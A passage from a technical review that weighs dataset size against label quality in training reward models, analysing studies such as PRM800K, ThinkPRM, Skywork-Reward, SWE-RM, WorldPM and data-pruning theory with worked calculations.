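Lightman and colleagues say that their two training sets are not directly comparable. People labelled each step of the solutions in one set, while an automatic answer check gave each solution in the other a single label. The solutions also differed because the researchers mostly gave their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the human-labelled set end in the right answer, so the researchers did not train an outcome reward model on that set alone. They tried adding its solutions to randomly drawn ones, but this did not improve the outcome reward model.

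The difference in size depends on whether one counts solutions or labels. The 75,000 solutions in the small dataset have about 800,000 step labels. A large dataset with a hundred solutions to each of 12,000 problems would have 1.2 million labels at one per solution, so the small dataset has about two-thirds as many labels as the large one.

The dataset was also expensive to make. The labellers produced almost 1.1 million step labels, but about a quarter were left out of the training set because they came from quality checks or unfinished tasks. For most of the project, OpenAI accepted only labellers who agreed with its own labels on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test, and it removed people whose work later got worse. The labels were made carefully, but some may be wrong.

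To separate these differences, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with models that had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large process reward model as the labeller. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- An answer check passed each solution whose final answer was right.
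- The large reward model passed each solution in which it accepted every step.
- The large reward model labelled each step up to the first one it rejected.

They then compared the resulting reward models by best-of-500 accuracy. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model gave noticeably better results than those from the answer check.

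This control separates two effects that the main experiment combined. The two sets of whole-solution labels differ only in which solutions pass, so the gap between them measures the value of more accurate labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The step labels and the large model's whole-solution labels come from the same labeller, so the gap between them measures the value of finer labels. Both effects appear with the same number of solutions. Neither comparison shows what human labelling adds, because the labels that performed better in each came from a model, although that model had learned from human labels.

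Lightman and colleagues conclude from the control's scaling curves that a little step labelling gives similar results to a lot of whole-solution labelling. This fits an earlier finding by Uesato and colleagues (2022) that the two methods gave similar error rates on grade-school problems, but step labelling needed less data. So a smaller set of solutions can make up for its size if each solution carries more information.

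### A thousand written verifications

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, report a much more extreme ratio. Their generative verifier, ThinkPRM, learned from 1,000 written verifications with about 8,000 step labels, and it beat a conventional process reward model trained on 712,000 labels. They built the small dataset as follows:

1. Take solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues.
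2. Prompt QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to discuss each step and mark it correct or incorrect.
3. Keep a verification only if every mark matches the human label, the format is right and the text is no longer than 4,096 tokens.
4. Stop at 1,000 verifications, about half of them for correct solutions.

Reasoning models of several sizes were fine-tuned on this data. The conventional model started from the same base model and was trained to classify each step, using all of PRM800K.

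ThinkPRM beat the conventional model by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. With base models of 1.5 billion parameters, it also led by about 5 points on MATH problems in a search that used the reward model to score partial solutions and then extended the best ones. Although all its training data was mathematical, the 14-billion-parameter version led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. In best-of-N selection on MATH problems, ThinkPRM did about as well as the conventional model or better.

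Some of these tests were small. The physics set has 86 questions, so a difference of 8 points is about seven questions. The MATH tests used 100 problems, so a 5-point lead is five problems. The ProcessBench result comes from about 2,000 solutions and is more reliable.

The base model was the same in both cases, but it helped ThinkPRM much more. A reasoning model has already learned to check mathematical work in writing, and a classifier makes little use of that skill. Before any fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 72.8 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 67.8 on the Omni-MATH part. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 87.3 and 85.7. But a different prompt, which asked for the first wrong step, had already raised them to 77.7 and 76.6 without any training. (These F1 scores seem to count only the verdict on the whole solution, since the paper gives a random baseline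 of 39.1 and 32.7. They are not comparable with the earlier ProcessBench scores, which require finding the first wrong step.)

Much of what the models learned from the 1,000 examples seems to have been how to finish a verification properly. Before fine-tuning, between 13% and 19% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs were unusable, often because it got stuck in loops or ran out of space. Afterwards, 2.3% were unusable. The effect was even clearer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose unusable outputs fell from 51.4% to 1.4% while its F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 5.0, far below the random baseline, to 76.3. A model can plausibly learn to finish in the right format from a thousand examples, but it is unlikely to learn much mathematics from them.

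ThinkPRM also used much more compute for each verdict. It typically generated between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, while the conventional model processed each solution once and generated no text. Averaging four verifications added more than 5 points in the guided search. The comparisons matched the number of solutions rather than the compute, so a developer using the conventional model could have sampled more solutions for the same compute. That might not have been enough to match ThinkPRM, because the conventional model did worse on the physics questions when choosing among 32 solutions.

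The conventional model may also have underperformed because Khalifa and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, which the Qwen team had found to be a worse rule for models trained on human labels.

Their test of the filter is a fairer comparison. They built two datasets from the same kind of verifications. The strict filter required every step mark to match the human labels and kept 65,000 verifications. The loose filter required only that the last mark agree with whether the final answer was right, and it kept 128,000. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each dataset, and the strict one gave a substantially better verifier with about half the data. The form of the label, the compute per verdict and the test were also the same, and the main difference was how many of the verifications contained wrong judgments.

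This result depends on human labels, even though a model wrote all the text. The count of 8,000 labels for the small set also excludes labels on solutions for which no verification passed the filter. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo labels where human labels don't exist, but some errors in those labels would get through the filter.

*Process Reward Models That Think* also compares training on 1,000 strictly filtered verifications with training on all 65,000. The larger set was clearly better on MATH problems for both model sizes, though somewhat worse outside mathematics. So 1,000 examples were enough for ThinkPRM to beat a different kind of reward model, but more data still helped in mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

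### Skywork-Reward

In the ThinkPRM experiment, the small and large datasets trained different kinds of model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Skywork-Reward* by changing only the data. They trained the same two base models with the same loss on preference pairs for general chat, safety and reasoning. They cut about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets to about 80,000.

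About 93% of the original pairs came from Magpie, a group of four datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, had scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The team ranked the pairs by the average score of their two answers and kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. This rule favours pairs in which both answers are good, whether or not the difference between them is clear.

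They also adjusted the ranking by hand. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model higher than answers from 70-billion-parameter ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of the two datasets written by older or smaller models. The adjustment changed which pairs they kept, but it could not correct a pair in which ArmoRM had preferred the wrong answer.

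For safety, they used pairs in which one answer complies with a request and the other refuses. They kept only adversarial prompts, and only pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. Using all the adversarial pairs had hurt the model's general performance more than it improved safety. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labeled pairs that the model has not yet learned to rank.

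The Skywork-Reward dataset is curated, but people labelled little of it. ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs and GPT-4 labelled another 8,504, for a total of 83%. Skywork-Reward is therefore evidence about selecting from automatic labels, not about replacing them with human ones.

The team compared the selected pairs with all 378,000 and with a separate public mixture of about 700,000. The table gives the RewardBench average for each dataset and the score on Chat Hard, a category of deliberately tricky pairs.

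| Training pairs | 8B model, average | 8B model, Chat Hard | 27B model, average | 27B model, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (separate mixture) | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| 378,000 (before selection) | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| 80,000 (after selection) | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

Both models score almost 6 points higher when trained on the 80,000 pairs than on the 700,000. But they already score 4.5 to 4.9 points higher when trained on the 378,000 pairs, which the team had before doing most of its selecting. The 378,000 and 700,000 pairs come from largely different sources, so this part of the gain mostly reflects the team's choice of sources.

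Selection itself added 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one, mostly from Chat Hard. Reasoning scores fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points, even though the selection rules favoured mathematics and coding.

Extra training does not explain the gain. The team trained for two epochs on both sets with a batch size of 128, which comes to about 5,900 updates for the 378,000 pairs and only 1,300 for the 80,000 selected pairs. But they report no run on 80,000 random pairs, so it is unclear whether the selection rules mattered. Cutting Magpie's share from 93% to 73% gave the other datasets more weight, which might have produced the same gain whichever Magpie pairs were kept.

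The maintainers of RewardBench told the team that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset might match prompts in the benchmark. The maintainers' matching script found 5,402 overlapping prompts in the selected data, about 7% of its pairs, and 15,349 in the 700,000-pair mixture, about 2% of its pairs. The team removed most of the overlapping pairs and trained again, and the averages rose to 93.1 and 94.3, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the high scores.

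A dataset can suit a benchmark too well even if the two share no prompts. Liu and colleagues later raised their scores to 95.5 and 96.8 with more filtering and 20,000 additional pairs, but said they could not tell whether this was overfitting or a real improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same team, casts doubt on the improvement. It found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 does not reliably improve results on other benchmarks. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge an answer regardless of its style, the retrained Skywork models scored 49.3 and 42.1, below the 50 expected from guessing. ArmoRM, which had labelled most of their training data and which they had beaten on RewardBench, scored 55.8.

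### 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs against 140,000 from HH-RLHF

A mismatch between dataset and test matters even more in the last result. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four public preference datasets. They report that models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperform those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF on RewardBench. SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness.

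This claim is stated without a RewardBench category, but the surrounding results suggest that it refers to Safety, where SafeRLHF was the best dataset at every sample size. The order of SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF was reversed on Reasoning, where HH-RLHF was the best dataset at every size. UltraFeedback, which has synthetic labels, was the best for Chat.

The comparison used the same base models, type of label and test, but different prompts, and the difference in prompts seems to explain the result. A model learns more about safety from a small dataset about safety than from a large one that is partly about something else. Shen and colleagues similarly conclude that a larger dataset is no better than a smaller one that is more relevant to the task. The comparison gives little evidence about whether SafeRLHF has better labels.

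SafeRLHF was also the dataset where additional examples helped most. On its own held-out pairs, each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the base model. Reaching 95% of the accuracy that the whole dataset gave took at least half of SafeRLHF, compared with 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. Stopping at 10,000 examples therefore loses more accuracy on SafeRLHF than on the other datasets, even though people cite SafeRLHF to show that 10,000 are enough.

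Shen and colleagues also compared selected pairs with random samples of the same size. They selected pairs whose two answers clearly differed in content, as measured by a text-embedding model. The selected pairs often helped the smallest base model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for base models with a billion parameters or more.

To test the effect of label errors, they also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. By the formula for random errors, swapping 30% of the labels is like losing 84% of them. If training on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF works nearly as well as training on all of it, a loss of that size should have a limited effect on accuracy.

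These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing is right half the time. A model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing. The worst result, 79%, came from HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter base model. If that model's best accuracy were 70%, it would have dropped to 55%, only a little better than guessing. The flips were random, so the experiment didn't test the effect of systematic errors.

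### What survives

The evidence for redundancy is good. Li and colleagues matched the results of their full automatically labelled dataset with a well-chosen 10% to 25% of it, and most of the datasets that Shen and colleagues tested gave nearly all of their benefit early. This is a reason to train on less data and save money, but it doesn't show that a smaller dataset gives a better reward model.

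There is also fairly good evidence that accurate labels help, at least in mathematics. With the same solutions and the same form of label, labels from the large OpenAI model worked better than those from the answer check. With the same base model and the same kind of text, 65,000 strictly filtered verifications worked better than 128,000 loosely filtered ones. However, both results depend on PRM800K, which was used to train OpenAI's labeller and to filter the verifications for ThinkPRM. It was also the human-labelled set in the Qwen comparison. Much of the evidence for careful labelling therefore depends on one dataset of mathematics solutions, and none of these studies compared reward models trained on human and automatic labels for the same examples.

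The stronger claim that fewer examples are better than more examples of the same kind has much less support. ThinkPRM improved on mathematics when its training data grew from 1,000 verifications to 65,000, and SafeRLHF kept improving with each doubling of its data. The main exception is Skywork-Reward, which gained about a point on a single benchmark when its data was cut from 378,000 pairs to 80,000, but had no random subset for comparison.

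## Data size and data quality, in reward models and in language models generally

While some teams have looked for smaller datasets, others have kept adding data and measured the effect. Their experiments are good evidence that more data helps, though in several of them it helped only under certain conditions.

### Coding agents, from 500 to 100,000 trajectories

The clearest scaling experiment comes from Shum and colleagues. Their reward model, SWE-RM, reads a trajectory, which is the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a software task, and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt solved it. The score compares the log probabilities of the two answers:

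$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}} .$$

They trained reward models from the same 30-billion-parameter base model, using between 500 and 100,000 trajectories. In the test, a coding agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real GitHub issues, and each reward model picked one attempt per task.

With more than about 20,000 training trajectories, selection generally improved as the reward model got more attempts to choose from. With fewer than 5,000, it could get worse. As with the 2021 verifier, a bigger pool gives the reward model more chances to score a wrong attempt above every right one. Shum and colleagues attribute these errors to attempts unlike anything in its training data. If a reward model makes this error on 5% of wrong attempts, the chance that it selects a wrong attempt is 10% when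 the pool has two of them and 56% when it has 16. With a 1% error rate, the chance with 16 wrong attempts would be only 15%.

Best-of-32 accuracy improved little after about 25,000 trajectories, but the scores kept getting better. They separated passing and failing attempts more clearly, and calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about 0.07 with 100,000. A team that looked only at best-of-32 accuracy would have stopped at a quarter of the data. That could be a serious mistake in reinforcement learning, where two reward models that select equally well can give very different results.

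Shum and colleagues also fixed the amount of training data and varied the ratio of passing to failing trajectories. They tested each reward model on attempts by two generators, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Passes to failures | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best-of-32, Flash (%) | Best-of-32, Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
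| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8 | 70.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0 | 69.4 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2 | 70.6 |

They chose a 2:1 ratio, which gave the best AUC and calibration for both generators. It was also practical, since passing trajectories were scarce and this ratio used all of them with the fewest failing trajectories. But the ratio barely affected ranking. Best-of-32 accuracy varied by at most 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, and the best result for Max came from 1:4.

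Calibration changed far more, and base rates probably explain much of the change. Max solves 67% of the tasks in a single attempt. A reward model trained on one pass for every eight failures learns that about 11% of attempts pass. If it gave every attempt a score of 0.11, its calibration error on Max would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. For Flash, which solves 51.6%, the same calculation gives 0.41, against a measured 0.349. A developer can correct this kind of error without more data by adding a constant to the log-odds of every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Base rates can't explain all of the change, though, because on Flash the 2:1 model was better calibrated than the 1:1 model, whose training mix was closer to Flash's real pass rate.

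Adding more sources of tasks had mixed effects. A reward model trained only on tasks from SWE-rebench, one of the public collections, reached an AUC of 0.814 on Flash and 0.774 on Max. Adding two more collections lowered these to 0.807 and 0.766, left best-of-32 accuracy unchanged, and slightly improved calibration.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: 26 million pairs out of 40 million

The Skywork team, which had cut 378,000 preference pairs to 80,000 in 2024, went in the other direction a year later. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million of them. The curation had two stages. The first involved people and ran for eight rounds, each of which went roughly like this:

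1. People check a set of pairs, starting from the team's earlier 80,000. They can use search engines and language models, and for code they have a model run the program, but they make the final decision. These are the "gold" pairs.
2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair, the team retrieves similar unchecked pairs: eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it got it right with probability p. A confident success at p = 0.9 brings in one new pair, while a narrow one at p = 0.6 brings in four.
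4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed tens of millions without human involvement. If the reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair unchanged. Otherwise, the team had the language models judge it again. A further check used a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair passed if its original label matched the preference of this model and that of either the language models or the main reward model. About 5 million pairs passed with no new labelling. The Qwen team's consensus filtering uses the same idea, but with Monte Carlo labels instead of trained reward models.

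The team tested size and curation together on an early version with 16 million pairs. Without curation, adding another 12 million pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the seed data. With curation, scores rose steadily as the data grew, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs.

Liu and colleagues also tried reusing the discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This helped at every stage, and for the final 8-billion-parameter model it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If swapping makes the discarded pairs useful, their original labels were probably wrong more often than right, which would explain why the uncurated data was so unhelpful. Adding bad pairs can make a dataset less useful even when most of its labels are correct, as an example with invented error rates shows. If 26 million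 pairs have 10% errors and another 14 million have 70%, then by the formula for random errors, the good pairs alone are as useful as 16.6 million clean ones. All 40 million together have 31% errors and are only as useful as 5.8 million clean pairs. Swapping the bad pairs lowers the overall error rate to 17% and makes the full set as useful as 17.4 million clean pairs.

Two smaller experiments tested who should check the pairs. In the first, language models and people filtered the same random sample. The language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, which could be chance, while people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold pairs added 0.9 to their gain. The first experiment comes closer to directly comparing human and automatic labels than anything in the better-known studies, though it covers a single round and the two filters may have kept different numbers of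 pairs.

The second experiment varied what the human labellers were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and code execution. Human judgement without these aids therefore improved the score only slightly over a model's judgement, and most of the gain came from looking things up and running the code.

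The results also show both redundancy and the value of volume in the same training run. In the early version, an 8-billion-parameter model passed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on only 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the data. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so stopping as soon as it took the lead would have given up much of the later improvement.

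### Millions of pairs that nobody was paid to label

Paid labellers can't produce tens of millions of preference pairs, so the largest experiments use labels that already exist. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on public forums. For each question, they took two answers and treated the one with more net votes as better. People wrote these answers, so they aren't samples from a generator, but the loss is the usual one for preference pairs.

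The source of the data strongly affected the results. With 800,000 pairs from each forum and the same 7-billion-parameter base model, StackExchange data gave a RewardBench score of 84.4, Reddit data 77.0 and Quora data 69.0. Data from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so narrowing the range of topics lowered the score surprisingly little.

The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, and what the extra data did depended on the type of test:

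- **Adversarial tests**, in which one answer reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question. The loss of all three models kept falling as a power law.
- **Objective tests**, in which one answer is verifiably correct. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them and the smallest on none. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.
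- **Subjective tests**, which record what people or GPT-4 preferred. No model improved steadily with more data.

The effect of answer length helps to explain why the adversarial tests needed so many pairs. In most of the StackExchange pairs, the better answer is also the longer one. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of these pairs correctly, but only 57% of the pairs in which the better answer was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A model can learn from a small sample that longer answers are usually better, but it needs much more data to learn the exceptions, because they are rarer and have less in common with each other.

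The flat results on subjective tests are harder to explain. The models relied less on length as training went on, while some judges still favoured long answers, which partly explains the results. But correcting for style did not make the scores rise with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

They also tested whether the forum data could replace other preference data. They fine-tuned reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from the plain base model or from WorldPM. For the 72-billion-parameter model, averaging the eight objective tests gives this:

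| Fine-tuning pairs | From the base model | From WorldPM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 75.5 | 3.3 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 78.1 | 79.0 | 0.8 |

A reward model that started from WorldPM and was trained on 7,000 carefully prepared pairs outperformed one trained on 100,000 pairs without WorldPM, but fell short of the one trained on 800,000. The three datasets differ in more than size, so comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the gain within each row comes from the forum data alone.

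Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further and removed preferences from most of the training. Their method, POLAR, takes two answers to a prompt from one language model (a₁ and a₂) and a third answer from a different one (b). The reward model scores pairs of answers, and it learns to give a higher score to the pair with the same origin:

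$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

These labels cost nothing and are always right, since they only record which model wrote each answer, not which answer is better. The reward model learns which answers are better in a second, much smaller round of training, on sets of three answers that people have ranked. The finished model scores an answer by comparing it with a good reference answer, so it needs a reference for every prompt.

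Dou and colleagues trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. The loss on held-out data followed power laws in the number of parameters N and the training compute C:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}.$$

Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 2.9%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 7.6%. Neither formula includes the number of labels, though people sometimes cite them as scaling laws for reward data. The team made sure that data was never the bottleneck. The loss also measures how well the model distinguishes between language models, which is only indirectly related to how well it judges answers.

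Benchmark scores after reinforcement learning give better evidence that the large, unlabelled first round of training helps. A generator that averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks reached 59.7 with a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human rankings. Adding reference answers raised this to 60.8, and adding the first round raised it to 63.2. Reward models that skipped the first round had looked competitive on preference tests, so those tests did not show most of its benefit.

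### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

A team with only a few human labels can also use them to produce more. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on a language model's internal activations for 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label 50,000 more. They trained generators directly on these labels with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, but the probe is itself a small reward model.

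They compared the resulting generators with ones trained on original labels from HH-RLHF, using a language model to judge which answered better. Four of the five generators did better when trained on the probe's 50,000 labels than on 500 original labels. Four also did better with the probe's labels than with 1,000 original labels, but this time the four included the smallest generator and not a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. All five did worse with the probe's labels than with 2,500 original labels.

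The formula for random errors predicts this fairly well. On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with the original labels between 57% and 62% of the time. The formula makes 50,000 probe labels equivalent to 980 original labels at 57% agreement and 2,880 at 62%, and the observed crossover lies in that range. This match may be partly luck, because a linear probe's errors are unlikely to be random. The original HH-RLHF labels are also noisy, since annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so each human label might be harder to replace in a cleaner dataset.

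The 50,000 labels contain no more human judgement than the 500. Anything they add must come from the language model, whose activations separated good answers from bad ones to some extent before anyone trained the probe.

### Small datasets for fine-tuning language models

The best-known claims for small datasets concern fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. *LIMA* (2023) reported that 1,000 carefully curated examples were enough for a strong pretrained model to give competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. It also reported that the examples took a lot of mental effort to write, and that the model was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer.

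*AlpaGasus* (2023) did the same with automatic selection. It kept 9,000 of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, and models trained on them beat models trained on the full dataset on four test sets. They also beat models trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples, a control that Skywork-Reward and several other reward-model studies lack. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) extended the argument to reasoning.

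Work on coding agents in 2026 has tested the idea with better controls. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write and revise a filter for trajectories. One model proposes rules and a scoring rubric, another picks which of two trajectories would make the better training example, and the first revises the filter where the filter's ranking differs from that choice. The final filter scores each trajectory separately, and the top 1,000 become the training set. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on data from two pools and measured the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

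| Training data | Pool of 4,286 (%) | Pool of 17,220 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 at random | 61.7 | 52.9 |
| 1,000 chosen by the filter | 64.0 | 56.5 |
| The whole pool | 63.1 | 54.0 |

In the smaller pool, training on a chosen thousand examples scored 2.3 points higher than training on a random thousand, and training on the whole pool scored 1.4 points higher. In the larger pool, the gains were 3.6 and 1.1 points. The chosen thousand beat the full pool both times, but by small margins. Repeated tests of the same trained model had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.0 points, which don't include the variation from retraining.

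The redundancy is easier to see. In the smaller pool of 4,286 trajectories, a random 200 (under 5%) raised the score to 58.7%, about half the gain from using all of them.

Passing the tests was a poor guide to which trajectories to keep. Choosing only trajectories that solved their task gave 61.9% in the smaller pool, hardly better than random. In pairs where one attempt passed and the other failed, the judge preferred the failed attempt as a training example 28.3% of the time, since a failed attempt can still contain a sound diagnosis. For 90.1% of the issues in this pool, all attempts had the same outcome, so the outcome couldn't rank them. A reward model has to learn to predict the outcome, so for that purpose a failed attempt with good reasoning is useful training data because it looks like a success.

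Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found stronger evidence in favor of volume. Han trained an older 7-billion-parameter model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, chosen either at random or by a score based mostly on how well the agent avoided repeating its errors. Models of this kind solve only about 1% of the tasks, so Han measured loss on held-out trajectories instead of the solve rate. Going from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by about 12.7%, while choosing them by score rather than at random changed it by less than 1%.

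With 2,000 trajectories, Han reports a 3.6% advantage for the chosen data and treats it as a sign that selection matters more at larger scale, but the test trajectories behind that result were picked with the same score. On randomly picked test trajectories, the loss was 0.3943 for the chosen data and 0.3939 for random data. On low-scoring ones, the chosen data did worse, with a loss of 0.4269 compared with 0.4190. Selection seems to have improved the model on one kind of trajectory but not overall.

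The two studies are hard to compare directly, because loss can keep falling after the share of solved tasks has stopped rising. Still, their base models differed greatly in ability. The model that gained half its improvement from 200 trajectories could already solve more than half of the tasks, while the model that kept improving with each doubling of the data could solve almost none.

### Which examples to keep

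The best rule for selecting training examples might depend on the size of the dataset, according to a theoretical analysis in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies a perceptron, a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers yes if the sum is positive. A "teacher" perceptron labels random examples, and a "student" perceptron tries to recover the teacher's weights from them. Examples are harder the closer they are to the boundary between yes and no. The theory predicts that it is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

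A simpler learner than theirs shows why. Suppose the student estimates the teacher's weights by reversing the sign of every example labelled no, then averaging all the examples. With N weights and P examples, the average has a component of length m in the teacher's direction and a random component of length about √(N/P). Here m is the examples' average distance from the boundary, so easy examples give a stronger signal. If P = N, random examples have m = 0.80 and the student misclassifies 29% of new cases. The easiest tenth of a large pool has m = 2.06 and gives an error rate of 14%. The hardest tenth has m = 0.06 and gives an error rate of 48%, which is little better than guessing.

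Once the student has learned roughly where the boundary is, it already gets the easy examples right, so more of them add nothing. The remaining errors are all close to the boundary, and only hard examples can show exactly where it lies. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in which examples help most when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

They also showed that good selection could in principle beat the usual power law, under which reducing the error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data. But this requires measuring difficulty accurately and keeping a smaller share of the examples as the pool grows. Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples helps at first, but the error then goes back to following the power law. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, most of the ten measures they tested did poorly. *Data pruning and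 neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that scoring examples one by one is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, where most such methods do worse than random choice.

In the perceptron theory, the teacher's labels are always right, so a hard example is always useful. Reward models have another problem, because an example in automatically labelled data can look hard when its label is wrong. If the Skywork team had kept the pairs their reward model got most wrong, they would have collected many that later proved more useful with the labels swapped. Instead, they rechecked pairs where the model disagreed with the label, which is much safer.

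The best filter also depends on how long training lasts. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models that match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million examples. A popular filter kept the best-matching 10%. When training covered 128 million examples in total, counting repeats, the filtered data gave 7.5% higher average accuracy over 18 tasks than the unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered example about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

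Goyal and colleagues describe this with a utility b that decays each time the model sees the example again:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}.$$

Here k is the number of times the model has already seen an example, and τ is a half-life. If a filtered example starts out twice as useful as an unfiltered one, then after τ repeats it is only as useful as a new unfiltered example, and further repeats make it less useful. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of examples worked best in a short training run, while keeping 40% was better in a run twenty times as long.

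Reward models usually train for only one or two epochs, so repetition isn't the main reason that small datasets fail. It becomes a risk when a developer cuts the dataset to a tenth of its size but keeps the number of training updates the same.

### Drawing out an ability and covering the cases

These experiments suggest why some reward models need much more data than others. If the base model can already do the task, a few examples may be enough to bring out that ability. ThinkPRM needed only 1,000 verifications because its base model had already learned to check mathematics in writing. The linear probe worked for a similar reason. If the base model lacks the ability, more pairs may not supply it. WorldPM's 7-billion-parameter model got worse on hard science questions as its training data grew.

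A reward model needs more data when it has to judge many kinds of attempt. SWE-RM's base model was good at coding, but after training on 500 trajectories it was still badly calibrated and easy to fool. It had to judge each attempt in a single token, with no room to reason, and coding sessions can go wrong in many different ways. Estimating the pass rate of one kind of attempt to within about 0.05 takes around 100 labelled examples of that kind, so 200 kinds with different pass rates would take 20,000 examples, even if every label is right. Careful labelling lowers the number somewhat, but the model still won't see kinds of failure that the dataset leaves out.

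Selection can even make calibration worse, because favouring hard or evenly balanced examples changes the share of passes in the training data, and the ratio experiment suggests that the scores shift with that share. A developer who trains on selected examples should therefore set aside a random sample of the generator's outputs and use it to recalibrate the scores.

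## What a reward model learns from prompts that all pass or all fail

Prompts whose sampled answers all pass or all fail add labels to a dataset but no pairs of a passing and a failing answer. Whether these labels are useful depends on the loss function and on what the developer wants to use the scores for.

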